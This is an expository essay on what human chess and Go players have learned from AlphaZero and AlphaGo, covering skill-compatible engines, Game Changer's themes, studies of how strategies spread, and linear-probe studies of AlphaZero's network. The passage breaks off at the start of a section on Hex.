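The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly as many as the words an educated adult knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was far too high, since a player might use the same chunk for White and Black, or for both sides of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this by showing 25 players positions in mirror image. Players recalled positions less well when they were reflected left to right, even though this preserves every attack and defence and so should make no difference to someone who remembers only how pieces relate to each other. A computer model that stored each pattern with its exact squares also did worse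 on the reflected boards, placing about 53% of the pieces instead of 65%. This supports the higher estimate, though 50,000 is only an order of magnitude.

Reaching this level takes tens of thousands of hours of practice, according to *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*. At four hours a day, 20,000 hours is nearly 14 years, and a player who learned 50,000 chunks in that time would learn ten a day. Masters have also memorised roughly 100,000 opening moves. Much of this knowledge is specific to the openings a player uses. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* cites an experiment in which players did so much worse in openings they didn't play that a grandmaster would drop to the level of a master.

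Human chess skill therefore seems to rest on a great many small pieces of knowledge. Nobody knows how many AlphaZero has. Its network has 27.6 million weights, but a single weight doesn't correspond to a single piece of knowledge. AlphaZero also learned from far more games than a person could. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than half a percent of the number AlphaZero played in training. If AlphaZero has the same kind of knowledge as a master but more of it, a few lessons could pass on only a tiny part.

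Holding also argued that search matters more to human players than the chunking theory allows. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a reply to him, defends the theory by arguing that recognising patterns makes a small search effective. AlphaZero supports this reply to some extent, since its search would be useless without the policy to guide it.

### Why copying the best move can backfire

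Players often follow an engine's recommendation and then don't know what to do next, even if the recommendation is correct. $V^{AZ}(s)$ is the average result from position $s$ if AlphaZero plays both sides, and $V^{h}(s)$ is the average result if a particular human takes over one of them. AlphaZero's training teaches the network to estimate $V^{AZ}$, but the human needs the move that leads to the highest $V^{h}$, which may not be the one that leads to the highest $V^{AZ}$. Two bishops against a knight is an extreme case, because a player who copies the first move of a 66-move win but cannot find the other 65 will probably only draw.

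As an invented example, suppose a player has a choice between a sharp move and a quiet one. With perfect play the sharp move has an expected score of 0.9, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But the player must then find the only good move six times in a row, and any slip loses. The quiet move has an expected score of 0.7, and each slip over the next six moves costs just 0.05. If the player goes wrong on a fraction $e$ of moves, the expected scores are

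$$\text{sharp: } 0.9\,(1-e)^6 \qquad\qquad \text{quiet: } 0.7-0.3e$$

| Error rate | Sharp move | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The two moves are equally good for a player who errs on about 4.4% of moves, or one in 23. A player who errs on one move in ten loses almost a fifth of a point by following the engine's advice. The example assumes an opponent who punishes every error. The sharp move would do better against another human, especially one who also had difficult moves to find.

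### Engines for weaker partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether an engine could do better by allowing for a weaker player's mistakes. They paired strong engines with Maia, a program that imitates human players of a chosen level. They mostly used its weakest version, which learned from players rated about 1100 on Lichess, roughly the bottom fifth. In one type of game, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult. In another, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with it.

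The standard team consisted of Maia and a small version of Leela, which still played at about 3,050. The researchers built three engines to replace Leela on the other team. The first ran AlphaZero's kind of search with Maia's network in place of Leela's. The second was a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 of these team games. The third, Expector, took several good moves and predicted what would follow each one for every possible result of the next two coin flips. It then played the move with the best average outcome.

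All three beat Leela in both types of game. Over thousands of coin-flip games, with a draw counting as half a win, Expector's team scored 66.5%, the Maia-based search 56.5% and the retrained Leela 55%. In hand and brain, the scores ranged from 55% to 60%. But all three were much weaker than Leela at normal chess, where Expector scored 14% against it and the Maia-based search less than 1%. Being weaker did not help by itself, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% in the coin-flip games.

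Expector made slightly worse moves than Leela, but its team made smaller mistakes overall. Expector's average move reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. The average move by Expector's partner reduced it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Expector achieved some of this by setting traps for the Maia on the other team, rather than by helping its partner. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The 57% is the better guide to what a human student might gain, and it is a modest improvement. Hamade and colleagues suggest that a move should count as interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively, even if nobody can explain it. They point out that a short explanation may not exist. Computer scientists believe that evaluating game positions in general is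 outside NP, the class of problems whose answers come with short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

The researchers tested the engines with programs that imitate 23 individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900, not with human partners. Expector, which treated each of them as a typical player of about the same level, had a median score of 53.3% and clearly beat Leela with 18 of them. But when the researchers replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to the same level, Expector kept choosing moves to suit Maia's mistakes and scored only 44%. An engine that picks moves for a weaker player apparently has to account for which mistakes that player makes, as well as how many.

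## What players learned by studying the games of AlphaZero and AlphaGo

Chess players have always learned by playing through the games of stronger players, and they soon did the same with AlphaZero's games, which requires no access to the network. An expert looks for moves that a strong human would not have played, works out what they achieve and gives the idea a name. Players therefore learn only ideas that someone has been able to put into words. It is harder to tell whether those words describe what AlphaZero does, and whether players who know the ideas win more games.

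### Seven themes

DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. For *Game Changer* (2019), it also gave Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, unpublished games, AlphaZero's evaluations and interviews with its programmers. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, they analysed thousands of games. Sadler compared this to finding "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past".

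The book sorts AlphaZero's play into seven themes. AlphaZero finds secure advanced squares for its pieces, which players call outposts. It keeps its own pieces mobile and restricts the opponent's, especially the king. It advances a rook's pawn close to the enemy king. It favours positions where the two sides have bishops on opposite colours. It gives up material for time, space or lasting damage to the opponent's position. It often castles on the opposite side from its opponent before attacking. The seventh theme is defence.

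One endgame against Stockfish shows how Sadler worked. AlphaZero, playing Black, had a pawn deep in White's position on a3, facing a weak white pawn. Sadler thought the a3 pawn was one of Black's best assets and expected AlphaZero to build its play around White's weak pawn. Instead, AlphaZero let Stockfish take the a3 pawn. While White's knight went to the edge of the board to capture it, Black pushed its pawns on the other wing and shut the white king into the corner. Twenty-three moves later the king was still shut in, and Stockfish lost because it could not stop another black pawn from promoting. Sadler's summary, which any club player can understand, is that AlphaZero gave up material to make the opponent's pieces passive, then exchanged the few that were still active.

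Sadler and Regan also suggest that AlphaZero's style comes from how it evaluates positions. Stockfish judges a position by the single best line it can find, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has searched. AlphaZero may therefore head for positions where many continuations are good, much as people choose a position because it feels promising and work out the details later.

### The march of the rook's pawn

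The best-known theme is the advance of the rook's pawn. In a common defensive formation, Black castles on the kingside and puts a pawn on g6 and a bishop on g7, which guards the dark squares around the king. White pushes the pawn in front of the king's rook from h2 to h4 and then h5. Traditionally, White then opens the h-file and attacks along it, but AlphaZero often pushes the pawn to h6 and leaves it there.

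Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, tried this against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in June 2019. Peter Heine Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, explains the game in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019). Carlsen let Mamedyarov take a pawn on the far side of the board and used the time to push his h-pawn to h6, which drove the bishop from g7 into the corner at h8. Black's king on g8 now had no legal move, because Black's own pieces filled four of the five squares around it and the white pawn covered the fifth. The bishop could not safely move either, because white pawns guarded every square it could reach. Black could try to free it by pushing the f-pawn, but that would open a diagonal to the king, and a check along it could be deadly. White was a pawn down and had no immediate threat, yet Nielsen considers Black's position strategically lost.

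Mamedyarov nevertheless drew in 46 moves. AlphaZero had won a model game with the same plan in the same opening, even though the queens were traded by move 13. A cramped king can apparently remain a handicap long after the danger of a quick checkmate has passed.

The theme is easy to state, but knowing it isn't enough to decide when to push the pawn. A pawn on h6 is far from its defenders, and advancing it may have weakened White's own king. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's programmers, told Sadler and Regan that conventional engines apply ideas such as mobility with little or no selectivity and so have to give them low weights. A neural network can learn where an idea applies and give it a large weight there. If Lai is right, much of AlphaZero's advantage comes from choosing when to use familiar ideas, which a list of themes doesn't capture.

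### What Carlsen took from the games

At a press conference in June 2019, Carlsen said, "I have become a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

Nielsen traces several of Carlsen's choices that year to *Game Changer*. One involves king mobility, the book's term for the number of squares available to the king. Sadler and Regan's statistics suggest that AlphaZero values this more than traditional engines do, even in the opening. In a well-known position against Levon Aronian, White had always castled kingside, where the king looks safe behind its pawns. Carlsen castled queenside, into open space. His king had four available squares and Aronian's had two. Nielsen says it would be bold to call this better than the usual plan, and Aronian held a draw.

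Carlsen followed AlphaZero more closely against Maxim Matlakov, in an opening where White gives up a pawn for lasting pressure. One black move would have transposed into a game that AlphaZero had played against Stockfish, but Matlakov didn't play it, and Carlsen had to continue on his own. At move 21 he chose the right plan but carried it out with the wrong move, and Black's position was objectively fine. Matlakov was short of time, erred and lost. Carlsen won partly because of AlphaZero's idea and partly because it was hard to defend against with little time left.

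In another case, Carlsen used a surprising pawn sacrifice from an AlphaZero game in a fast tie-break game against Wesley So. He drew, which was enough for Black to win the tie-break. But AlphaZero had played the sacrifice in an experiment where its programmers imposed the first nine moves. Nielsen explains that AlphaZero rated the resulting position poorly and chose the sacrifice as the least bad option. A reader who had only the game might have concluded that AlphaZero had chosen the whole line.

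Nielsen's account is valuable because he knew Carlsen's preparation firsthand. But he selected striking games, without counting how often Carlsen used these ideas before and after 2017, and he wrote for a magazine whose publisher had also released *Game Changer*.

### Whether the ideas spread

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for causal evidence that top players learned from AlphaZero. The abstract of their paper, "AlphaZero Ideas", appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). They treated AlphaZero's arrival as a shock from outside the chess world, so that a later change in how top players played could be its effect. The new idea they emphasised was the advance of the h-pawn. They concluded that at least Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, learned and adopted ideas from AlphaZero, and that other players may have too.

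This conclusion is firm only for Carlsen, and he already knew how to use the h-pawn before AlphaZero existed. Sadler and Regan reprint a 2007 game in which Carlsen, then a teenager, pushed the pawn to h5, used it to threaten the dark squares around Vasily Ivanchuk's king, and won. AlphaZero could still have changed how often he thought the push was worth playing.

Top players also had other ways to learn this. Leela came out in 2018, and anyone could run it at home on any position. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, says that the h-pawn advance is "not at all new", but that neural-network engines rate it much more highly than older engines did. He describes a line with this idea against the Grünfeld Defence that became sharply more popular from 2019, when top players were starting to use such engines widely. *Game Changer* appeared the same year. A grandmaster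 who pushed the h-pawn in 2019 could have got the idea from AlphaZero's games, the book, Leela's analysis or a loss to another player who had learned it from one of these. Leela is based on AlphaZero, so AlphaZero deserves some credit in every case. But a player who looks up the move Leela recommends in a particular opening has not necessarily learned a concept.

A sharper test would check whether players push the h-pawn more often in unfamiliar positions that suit it. Players who had learned the general idea should do so, while players who had memorised engine lines should push it more often only in openings they had prepared. *AlphaZero Ideas* may be right about Carlsen, but the evidence for players in general is thinner. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes the increase in h-pawn pushes among top players only as an anecdotal impression.

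Even if the ideas spread, they may not have helped much. The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, lists a few more ideas that he associates with AlphaZero, such as occasionally putting the queen in the corner on a1 and returning to openings from the early 20th century. He calls them "innovative but ultimately modest advances" that improved the quality of play by a barely noticeable amount. He estimates that online chess has raised playing standards far more, and that ordinary endgame study with a standard engine would too. He also doubts that AlphaZero had much to do with Carlsen not losing a game in 2019. These are an informed observer's guesses and are not based on measurements.

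Ratings cannot easily show whether players learned from AlphaZero, because they are relative. If everyone learns the same thing, nobody's rating needs to rise. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) compared classical games from before and after the Covid pandemic. The frequencies of wins and draws had changed as though each rating now stood for a stronger player, with the largest difference at low ratings. Adjusting for this difference accounts for more than 90% of the change, and they take this as a sign that players at every level had adopted new technology. The result suggests a broad improvement, but gives no reason to credit AlphaZero's ideas in particular.

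Early chess computers also helped players improve, even though they had no new ideas for a master to discover. *Training With AI* examines the spread of these computers and finds that they helped by standing in for scarce human training partners, which gave players more practice.

### Move 37

Go gives a clearer example of an idea that experts had rejected. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Stones on the third line from the edge are good for securing territory along the side, and stones on the fourth for influence over the centre.

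In March 2016, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. In an account reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, says that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The usual objection is that this lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. Some onlookers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The stone later worked together with others in the centre, and AlphaGo won the game.

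Go players already had a name for the move, but they learned that a rule about where to play it was too strict. Silver says that they now regard such a move as reasonable. People can state and use this knowledge, though they could not have learned from one game how often the exception applies.

AlphaGo Zero, the later version that learned without human games, changed more of the standard repertoire. Go players memorise joseki, which are sequences of corner moves that give both sides a fair result. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the sequences people play, then abandoned some of them for its own. Silver told the same interviewer that top players now study and use AlphaGo Zero's sequences. Lai told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero similarly rediscovered common human chess openings during training and often dropped them when it found a refutation. Corner sequences are easy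 to pass on because a player can copy the moves even without knowing the reasons for them.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Researchers have measured decisions in Go more thoroughly than in chess. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have played. They rated a decision as better when the gap between the two was smaller. The analysis took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

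Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves, meaning ones that had not been played before, also became more common and became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, and that exploring improved their play. Dharna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people learned from AlphaGo's unconventional moves.

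The measure avoids the problem with ratings because it compares every player with the same program instead of with opponents who are also improving. But the program's estimates assume strong play afterwards, so a player can score well for a move without being able to follow it up. A professional who memorises the opening the program rates highest also gets an almost perfect score for each of its moves.

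A move that appears in no earlier recorded game may still be memorised, because the player may have found it at home with a computer. Professionals improved most in the early part of the game, which is what home preparation would produce. Better judgement would also produce this pattern, because calculation helps least in the early part and players depend most on inherited rules. Younger professionals gained more than older ones, perhaps because they were more willing to use the programs or better able to learn from them. Neither pattern shows how much players understood. The best evidence of understanding would be moves made after the game has gone beyond anything either player could have prepared.

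The size of the improvement is easier to establish than its cause. As in chess, the timing allows several explanations, because AlphaGo's victory, the publication of its games and the release of strong programs that anyone could use came within a few years of each other.

### How a machine's strategy survives among people

An experiment can avoid these difficulties by controlling who learns from whom. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on a network of 12 positions. Players made ten moves, each along a link worth between −50 and 400 points, and could see only the links from their current position. To reach the 400-point links, they first had to take at least three losses of 50. A player who took three losses and then seven 400-point links scored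 2,650, while one who always took the best immediate reward could score at most 2,000.

The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. These machines were small neural networks that had learned the winning strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 of the task's networks. People in the first generation practised on six. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

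Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 groups that began with machines. It lasted through every later generation in nine of these groups and disappeared from the other six. Groups that began with machines scored about 405 points more than the all-human groups in the first generation of learners, but about 229 more in the last. So people can pass on a machine's strategy after the machine is gone, though some of it gets lost.

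Players wrote down how they played, but the next generation never saw these notes, so they passed the strategy on without words. In the groups that began with machines, between 30% and 50% of players in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Some of the others may have followed the strategy without being able to describe it. Every network was new, so no player could succeed by memorising a route.

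Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's discovery to change what people do. The discovery must be hard enough that people would rarely make it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In simulations with artificial learners, strategies that were hard to transmit did not last, especially when learners could not easily tell who was doing well or when rewards were noisy.

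The researchers chose a task that met these conditions, so the experiment shows that such transmission can happen, but not that it usually does. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy unaided or could not learn it because it required a long and exact sequence of moves. The strategy in the chosen task fits in a short sentence, since a player only has to accept small losses early to reach large gains later. The 66-move win with two bishops against a knight is more like the pilot versions that people could not learn.

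Advancing the rook's pawn is easy to describe and imitate, but its advantage is hard to see. Suppose, as an invented example, that it adds 0.02 points to a player's average score per game, and that single results have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. After $n$ games the average is uncertain by $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. This uncertainty would shrink to the size of the gain after 400 games, and to half that size after 1,600. Players can't judge the plan from one season's results, so they have to trust AlphaZero's record or an engine's evaluation. Participants in the experiment had an easier task because they saw everyone's average score, and 87% of them copied the best player available.

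Feedback also seems to matter when people receive explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI advice. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and the right answers, the combination tended to do better, though the estimate is uncertain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, and the analysis measured joint performance, not what people could later do alone. Still, it gives some reason to think that explaining AlphaZero's themes to players works better if they can also test the themes and find out when they were wrong.

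People may decline a strategy even when they can state it and believe it works. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, learned from Meta's program Diplodocus to fall back on regions that are easy to defend. But he did not adopt its opening for Germany, which relies on France not attacking. He told Dharna and colleagues that the opening would probably raise his average result, but he hated the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

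### Whether experts see only what they can name

All seven of *Game Changer*'s themes use terms that chess players knew before AlphaZero, so experts may be finding only the part of its knowledge that they already have words for. Silver told Sadler and Regan that the network could in principle learn a feature such as an open file with doubled pawns, but could equally learn complex features that are useful to it and hard for people to interpret.

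The choice of examples adds to the problem. Nielsen says that AlphaZero's reputation for aggression came largely from the first ten published games. The later games also support that reputation, but AlphaZero often plays the Berlin Defence too, one of the most solid openings for Black. People who looked only for brilliant attacks could easily overlook its solid play.

Experts can still notice something new when they have only existing words to describe it. Sadler expected AlphaZero to keep the pawn on a3, and Go professionals did not expect a shoulder hit on the fifth line. In both cases the experts expected one move because of a familiar rule and the machine played another, so they knew where their understanding had failed. They could then describe the new plan by combining old words in a new way. Sadler and Regan could also count squares around the king in many games and find a preference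 that no single game would have revealed.

This method works best on moves that look wrong. It will tend to miss ordinary-looking moves that AlphaZero plays for unfamiliar reasons, because nothing prompts an expert to ask about them. It can also miss opportunities that nobody takes. Two months before Carlsen cramped his king, Mamedyarov had also played Black against Carlsen and could have pushed his own h-pawn to h3. He instead attacked along the h-file in the traditional way and drew. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have pushed the pawn, but nobody discussed the position in the live commentary or at the press conference. Nielsen could see the missed chance once the theme was familiar, so naming a theme can help people see more, although it can also limit what they look for.

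Experts may also give the wrong reasons for moves they do notice. DeepMind showed Sadler and Regan part of AlphaZero's search from a game against Stockfish in which it had given up two kingside pawns. Sadler had expected it to attack along one of the files this opened, but it worked to open the centre instead. The policy gave the highest probability, 30%, to a quiet bishop move, and 10% to a central pawn push. After the search had examined only 64 positions, the push had an expected score of 87% and the bishop move 60%. Sadler explains that opening the centre gives the bishops diagonals for an attack on the king. This is probably good chess advice, but it is Sadler's own interpretation, because the search tree contains only moves and numbers. Another expert might have explained the move differently, just as experts divided the same queen ending into different phases.

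A better test than asking players to explain AlphaZero's moves would be asking them to predict the moves. Researchers could give players who had studied the themes games they had not seen, and compare their predictions with those of equally strong players who had not studied the themes. Brinkmann and colleagues did something similar when they measured how often people chose the move their trained machines would have chosen, and found more agreement in groups that had begun with machines. If the players who had studied the themes predicted AlphaZero's moves much better than the others, that would show that the themes capture a real part of how it plays. Even then, the themes might describe the network's choices well but not how it makes them.

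## Looking for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games had to guess the reasons for its moves. McGrath and colleagues looked inside the network to see whether its activations contain concepts that chess players already have. The team, from DeepMind and Google Brain, included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They retrained AlphaZero from scratch and saved copies of the network during training so they could also see when each concept appeared.

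### How a linear probe works

The researchers first used programs to label many positions with the value of each concept. They took 93 evaluation functions from Stockfish 8, the version that *Game Changer* discusses, covering 13 topics, including mobility, king safety and the total score. They also wrote 116 simpler rules that test, for example, whether the side to move is in check or can capture the enemy queen. The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from a database of human play.

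Each layer of the network produces 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations $z_i$, with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$:

$$g(z)=\sum_i w_i z_i+b$$

If the concept is a number, such as a mobility score, $g$ is the probe's estimate of it. If the concept is a yes-or-no question, the probe turns $g$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

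Suppose a layer had only three activations, and a probe for "in check" had weights 2, −1 and 0 and a constant of −0.5. A position with activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 gives 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, which means a 75% probability of check. A position with activations 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 gives −0.9, which means a 29% probability. The third activation doesn't affect the result because its weight is zero.

To fit a probe for a numerical concept, a computer looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

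$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(z_n)-c_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

Here $c_n$ is the true value of the concept in position $n$, and $N$ is about 100,000. The first term is the probe's average squared error. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe must predict the concept from a small part of the layer. Training the probe does not change AlphaZero's weights.

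The researchers then tested each probe on 30,000 new positions. For numerical concepts they measured

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-g(z_m))^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They rescaled the scores for yes-or-no concepts in the same way, so that guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

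A probe might score just as well on the raw board, so a high score doesn't show that AlphaZero learned the concept. The researchers therefore fitted probes to the network's input and to an untrained network with random weights. Each side's piece count was easy to read from the input and from every layer at every stage of training, so its high score isn't evidence of learning. The researchers also fitted probes to random labels, and those probes scored zero everywhere.

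### What the network learned, and when

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues plotted the probe's score against the layer and the number of training steps. Many concepts that were hard to read from the input or an untrained network were easy to read from the trained one. The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 by layer 10, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Probes also accurately predicted whether a side could capture the queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate in one. The probe's score for mate threats kept rising through the layers, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves without any search.

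Other concepts scored badly. The number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop was hard to predict from any layer, and a few concepts scored close to zero in every layer. Many of the worst results involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights is part of the reason, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe may need many activations to track them. A low score can mean that the probe was too simple to find the concept, but it can also mean that the label was debatable. For example, Stockfish's overall score for threats was fairly hard to predict even though particular threats were easy, perhaps because AlphaZero detects the same threats but values them differently.

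Some concepts became readable in early layers and then less readable in later ones. In well-trained networks, this happened to Stockfish's scores for material, threats and imbalance (its term for combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair). The network may use this information and then discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

The probe's estimate of the total score was far too favourable to White in 12 positions. In all of them, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out the exchange first. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to evaluate such positions.

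For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then rose quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. Using only differences in piece counts, they got weights that approached the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. When they used six of Stockfish's scores instead, material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000. Stockfish's imbalance score, which includes a bonus for the bishop pair, ended up with almost no weight. AlphaZero may still value the bishop pair, but apparently not through a similar formula.

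### A different route from human history

AlphaZero's openings changed at about the same time as its concepts. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy gave all first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1.e4, the advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

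AlphaZero clearly didn't retrace the history of chess, because its choice of first moves narrowed during training, while human choices widened over time. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with 1.e4, and other first moves became common only later. Measured in bits, the variety of an equal choice among all 20 first moves is 4.32. AlphaZero began there and fell to 2.86, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. Human play rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the 20th century, equivalent to between three and four moves. The comparison is rough, because only 135 games survive from the early period and AlphaZero's training adds random variation to its play.

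Separate training runs also produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop goes to b5 on the third move, Black's main replies are the Berlin Defence and a pawn move to a6. People long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level, and many players now consider the two equally good. Two fully trained networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while two others gave the pawn move between 85% and 90%. Someone with access to only one of these networks might mistake its preference for a discovery about chess.

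Kramnik studied games between copies of the network from different stages of training before he saw any of the other results. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and lost it in bad exchanges, while the copy from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp. The copy from 64,000 steps understood king safety better and made long-term sacrifices that the 32,000-step copy underestimated. By 128,000 steps, the network could tell which attacks would fail, and it sometimes accepted the sacrificed material, defended and won. His account fits the measurements, in which the network learned about material before king safety.

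Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the team had the copies play from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The copy from 64,000 steps was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from 32,000 in sharp openings and 343 points stronger in quiet ones. Doubling the training again added 152 points in sharp openings and 123 in quiet ones. These results only weakly support Kramnik's view, because the differences between sharp and quiet openings are small and quiet openings produce more draws, which hide differences in skill.

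### Patterns that nobody could interpret

To look beyond the concepts they had defined, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into recurring patterns without any chess labels. They approximated the 256 activations for each square as a weighted sum of 36 patterns, called factors. The method allows no negative numbers, so factors cannot cancel each other out. They computed 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, or 720 in all.

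Some factors were easy to understand. One factor in the first layer marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so computing a bishop's longest moves takes several layers. A factor in the third layer counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Another seems to mark good moves, such as the capture of an undefended queen.

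The researchers could not explain most of the factors in later layers. Thomas McGrath told ChessBase that "there are loads of factors we don't understand yet". The researchers may have chosen the wrong number of factors, or the activations for a square may no longer describe what is happening around that square. Some factors may be too complex to understand without tracing how earlier layers produce them.

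Most probe scores stopped rising by about layer 10, so the second half of the network must be choosing moves or computing things the researchers didn't test for. Later researchers have looked for these things by searching for concepts without human labels and by splitting activations into sparse features.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe might respond to something that accompanies a concept, rather than to the concept itself. Testing it on new positions doesn't rule this out, since the two will usually occur together there too. It can be difficult to change a position so that only one of them is present. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

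Work on language models shows that the information a probe can read from a model can differ greatly from what the model uses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced what determined a probe's score in two small language models and found little overlap with what determined the models' output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers delete the direction a probe has found and measure how much worse the model performs.

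Researchers can also test a chess program by withholding a concept during training and seeing how much strength the program loses. Pálsson and Björnsson did this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with the small neural network that Stockfish now uses. They retrained it six times, each time leaving out every position with a particular feature, such as those where only one side has the bishop pair. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

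| Positions left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last feature was a control that should not matter, and its Elo loss is within the margin of error. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair in the normal network almost equally well, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across the six features, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. It rose to 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network and the Elo loss was compared with the drop in the probe's accuracy after retraining. Six features are too few for a precise estimate, and leaving positions out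 of training may remove other knowledge too. But the version trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, so the normal network seems to use what it learns from such positions.

Pálsson and Björnsson also showed that linear probes can miss information. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training continued, a linear probe became less accurate at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen, even though the network's reconstructions showed that the numbers contained this information.

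Sandmann and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a network uses human concepts. They found that the last layers of a Leela network increasingly favour safe play over aggression, as measured by concepts such as king safety and threats. They altered the activations to counteract this preference. The altered network played the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles where the original had found it in an earlier layer and then dropped it. Most of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggression might have had a similar effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the network has a broad preference for safety than that it uses any exact definition of king safety.

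### Concepts in play: the game of Hex

Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour in an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. Beginners learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other to connect the stones.

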